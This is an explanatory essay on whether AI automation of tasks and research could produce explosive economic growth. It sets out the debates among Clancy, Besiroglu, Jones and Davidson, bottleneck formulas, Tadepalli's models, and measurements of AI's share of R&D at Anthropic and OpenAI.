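Clancy's main example comes from work by Aghion, Jones and Jones on automated research. Inventing a technology takes an enormous number of tasks, from developing theories to working out how to manufacture the result, and nobody can skip any of them. Suppose machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks sit idle, progress is no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If they retrain for the remaining tasks, each one has twice as many workers and progress is twice as fast.

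Automation can also be gradual. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees enough people to put 1% more workers on each remaining task. Research is also getting harder, so each task takes 1% more hours every year. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this matches the twentieth century, when machines took over much human work but growth did not accelerate.

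Growth can become explosive in this example if AI takes over every task, or if it takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. If research gets harder because of progress rather than the passage of time, long-run growth is proportional to the yearly increase in workers per task. Growth of 20% would need about 10% more workers per task each year, so AI would have to take over roughly 60% of the remaining human tasks every decade, which is far faster than in the past.

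### How far can plentiful work replace scarce work?

Besiroglu objects that the example underrates what extra digital workers can do. If AI handles 75% of all tasks, ten times as many digital workers might match the effect of doubling every human input, and companies can supply those workers by buying more chips. Besiroglu concludes that output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude even if people still had to do the other quarter.

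A standard formula can test this. Economists raise the output of each task to a power ρ, average over all tasks and raise the result to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks dominate the average, and the more negative it is, the worse tasks substitute for one another. If AI makes output unlimited in a share γ of the tasks, those tasks drop out of the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is nearly zero. The workers then crowd into the remaining share, 1 − γ, and total output rises at most by a factor of

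(1 − γ)^(1/ρ − 1)

| Share of tasks AI makes unlimited | No substitution | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |

Clancy's doubling assumes that AI does half the tasks and that tasks cannot substitute for one another. Besiroglu's claim about three quarters of the tasks holds when ρ is −0.5 or −1, but fails if tasks cannot substitute at all. These figures are also upper limits. With ρ at −0.5 and AI doing three quarters of the tasks, a hundred AI workers for every person would raise output about 28-fold, and a thousand would raise it about 47-fold.

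Whether a 64-fold rise is explosive depends on how long it takes. It works out to 20% a year over 23 years, but only about 4% a year over a century. Besiroglu accepts this and says a sceptic has to show that automation will take something like a century.

The ceiling matters more if AI is mainly useful for research, because ideas get harder to find. With returns to research at 0.32, a lasting 64-fold rise in research effort eventually raises technology only about 3.8-fold above its previous path, about as much as a century of ordinary growth in research effort does. With λ at 1, technology would roughly triple in the first ten years, which is extraordinary but only half of the sixfold rise that explosive growth requires. The rest would have to come from AI producing goods and services.

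### Could automation go that fast?

Clancy replies that people have always been able to build more machines. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, and those workers moved to other jobs. As wages rose, the incentive to automate the remaining work grew. Spending on research grew too, yet the growth rate stayed the same.

Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, while an AI system that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Engineers also had to design those machines, whereas more computing power can make AI better at many tasks without much new engineering. The computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade. Besiroglu describes this as a 100-million-fold increase, but doubling at that pace for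 ten years gives about a millionfold increase. Besiroglu therefore expects the world to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after it has enough for the first 20%.

Clancy points out that this increase had not made the economy grow faster. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats computing power as a measure of automation, but it does not show what would happen once AI could do most tasks. In the table, the largest gains come when most tasks are already automated. At a ρ of −0.5, automating the first 25% of tasks raises the ceiling only 2.4-fold, while going from 75% to 90% raises it nearly 16-fold. Besiroglu similarly argues that bottlenecks may delay explosive growth and then make it more sudden.

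Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Robots may be hard to build, and some materials may be scarce. Many jobs leave no written record that AI could learn from, so it might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow. Audiences still pay to see live performers when they could watch better recordings at home. Drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and doctors and lawyers need licences. Rival advertisers and political parties would also waste some of the extra intelligence by using it against each other.

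No single item on the list would stop explosive growth, but Clancy argues only that each holds back a different part of the economy. Where nothing holds AI back, prices fall and the sector shrinks as a share of the economy, so the slow sectors make up a growing share.

Besiroglu thinks a shortage of materials would matter only if the economy could not do without the material, find a substitute or increase the supply about tenfold. Besiroglu is less sure about regulation. The cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year, which would make bans hard to enforce. The profits from AI would also give companies a strong incentive to get round the rules. Clancy points out that this reasoning depends on AI being powerful from the start. If the other bottlenecks keep AI from being very useful, there will be less pressure to change the rules.

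### Waiting for experiments

The sharpest disagreement is over the time experiments take. Researchers think of an idea, test it and revise it, and the tests often depend on slow processes such as the course of a disease. Besiroglu suggests running many tests at once. A company could launch dozens or hundreds of rocket designs together, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying a new design a year later. This would waste rockets, but a much richer economy could afford that. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some experiments with simulations, for example by predicting whether a drug is toxic.

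Clancy calls these replies speculative, and they work better in some fields than in others. Launching a hundred rockets at once can show which of a hundred designs is best, but engineers cannot use what they learn from one launch to improve the others. A trial testing whether a treatment still works after five years takes at least five years, however many patients enroll. Simulation is more promising for designing cars and chips, where the physics is well understood, than for studying a disease whose mechanism researchers are still trying to discover.

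Running tests in parallel also lowers λ, because more of the work overlaps. With λ at 0.5, a 64-fold rise in research effort would at first speed up progress only eightfold.

### A dispute over half the economy

Benjamin Jones, who helped build the model behind Clancy's example, had raised many of the same objections in a review of Davidson's report. He called growth of 30% a year very unlikely. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine, yet such progress has made farming a tiny part of the American economy. Jones also doubted that more machines always mean more output. Driverless cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might worsen traffic. The formula does not account for this problem because it assumes that output becomes unlimited in every task AI takes over.

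Davidson replied that, before such limits took hold, AI could give everyone as much expert medical advice, teaching or therapy as they wanted, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Jones answered that even if AI were infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using a ρ of −0.5, calculated a fourfold rise.

The formula gives the fourfold figure if workers stay on their current tasks. The exponent is then 1/ρ, or −2, so halving the number of scarce tasks multiplies output by 2². If workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises eightfold. Jones's 50% is harder to explain, because it requires a ρ of about −1.7 if workers stay, and no value of ρ gives less than a doubling if they move. Jones may have had in mind tasks that machines already do cheaply. If half the tasks accounted for only 13% of spending,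 making them free would raise output by about 50% at a ρ of −0.5. The gap between 50% and eightfold therefore depends largely on which half of the tasks AI improves, as well as on whether workers can change jobs.

### Jones's model of a laboratory

In 2025, Jones turned the objection into a model of research. Its main inputs are the share of research tasks that AI can do, AI's productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, measured by an exponent that plays the same role as ρ. Jones starts from today's laboratories, where about a third of spending goes on things other than human labour, and calculates how much faster progress becomes for each dollar spent.

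With the exponent at −1, making the existing machines infinitely productive would speed up progress only 2.25-fold. If such machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, the speed-up would be fourfold, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however productive the machines are. If AI took over 60% of those tasks, machines would have to become about a hundred times as productive to reach a tenfold speed-up, and at 80% only about ten times.

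These figures overstate AI's effect in fields that depend on equipment, because a faster computer does not improve a microscope or a particle accelerator. If AI could do only half of the tasks that machines now do, making it infinitely productive at them would speed up progress by just 44%. Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software than in drug development or particle physics.

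The value of −1 comes from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated the exponent in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. But they studied how well strong colleagues make up for weak ones in teams of people, which may be a poor guide to how well a million AI systems make up for a shortage of laboratory time. Jones also notes that computers now do calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

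Even a tenfold speed-up in some fields might do much less for the economy. Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back overall productivity. His multiples also apply only to the initial speed-up, which would fade as ideas got harder to find unless AI kept improving.

### When the share keeps shrinking

Jones asks what happens when AI takes over a given share of the tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lets that share keep growing. The model covers AI research with a fixed number of people and computers. It separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research each computer produces on those tasks.

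Progress can accelerate indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If capability stops improving, the tasks left to people limit progress, as in Clancy's example. Efficiency has to improve too, because otherwise a fixed stock of computers must cover more and more tasks as capability grows, and research cannot keep accelerating. The model can still produce an explosion even though people always do some of the research, because the ceiling in the table rises as their share of the tasks shrinks.

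Tadepalli estimates AI capability using the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of its growth to better software. If research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

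On these numbers, doubling research effort raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, far more than the twofold rise the condition requires. Efficiency barely meets its condition, with a return of 1.07, because it has been growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

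Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as a probability. Estimates of efficiency gains range from 2.6-fold over eleven years to 3.2-fold in one year, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. The model also omits the computing power that experiments use, which could be the most important bottleneck in AI research.

The finding that capability is growing fast enough depends on assuming that only length makes a task hard for AI. But a short decision about which experiment to run may be harder to automate than a week of programming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which include tasks that call for judgement. When AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable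 Tasks* (2026). If such decisions make up even a small share of research and AI remains unable to make them, the ceiling will stop rising, however long the tasks that AI can complete become.

### How much research does AI do now?

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It estimates that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, with people only supervising. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

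γ is the share of tasks that no longer need people. Supervision takes people's time, so on a strict reading γ is still zero. Putting 26% into the formula instead would give a ceiling of between 1.4-fold and 2.5-fold. Anthropic also weights each category by the staff time spent on it and, as Tadepalli notes, has not published the list of tasks or their individual ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the other 74% is work that AI will soon take over or the decisions on which everything else depends.

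By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). This figure measures effort rather than results. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects that, as the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time, overall progress will lag behind such figures.

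At Anthropic, people's ability to review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, even the amount of code can increase only up to a limit, however fast coding becomes.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for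 the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The 80% figure is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share below half. One version of the argument makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling the pace of progress on the same computers takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. Under this equation, enough AI researchers could always make up for a shortage of computers, though the number needed would rise steeply, whereas with a negative ρ no number would be enough. We cannot tell which description is right from a doubling observed while both inputs were growing.
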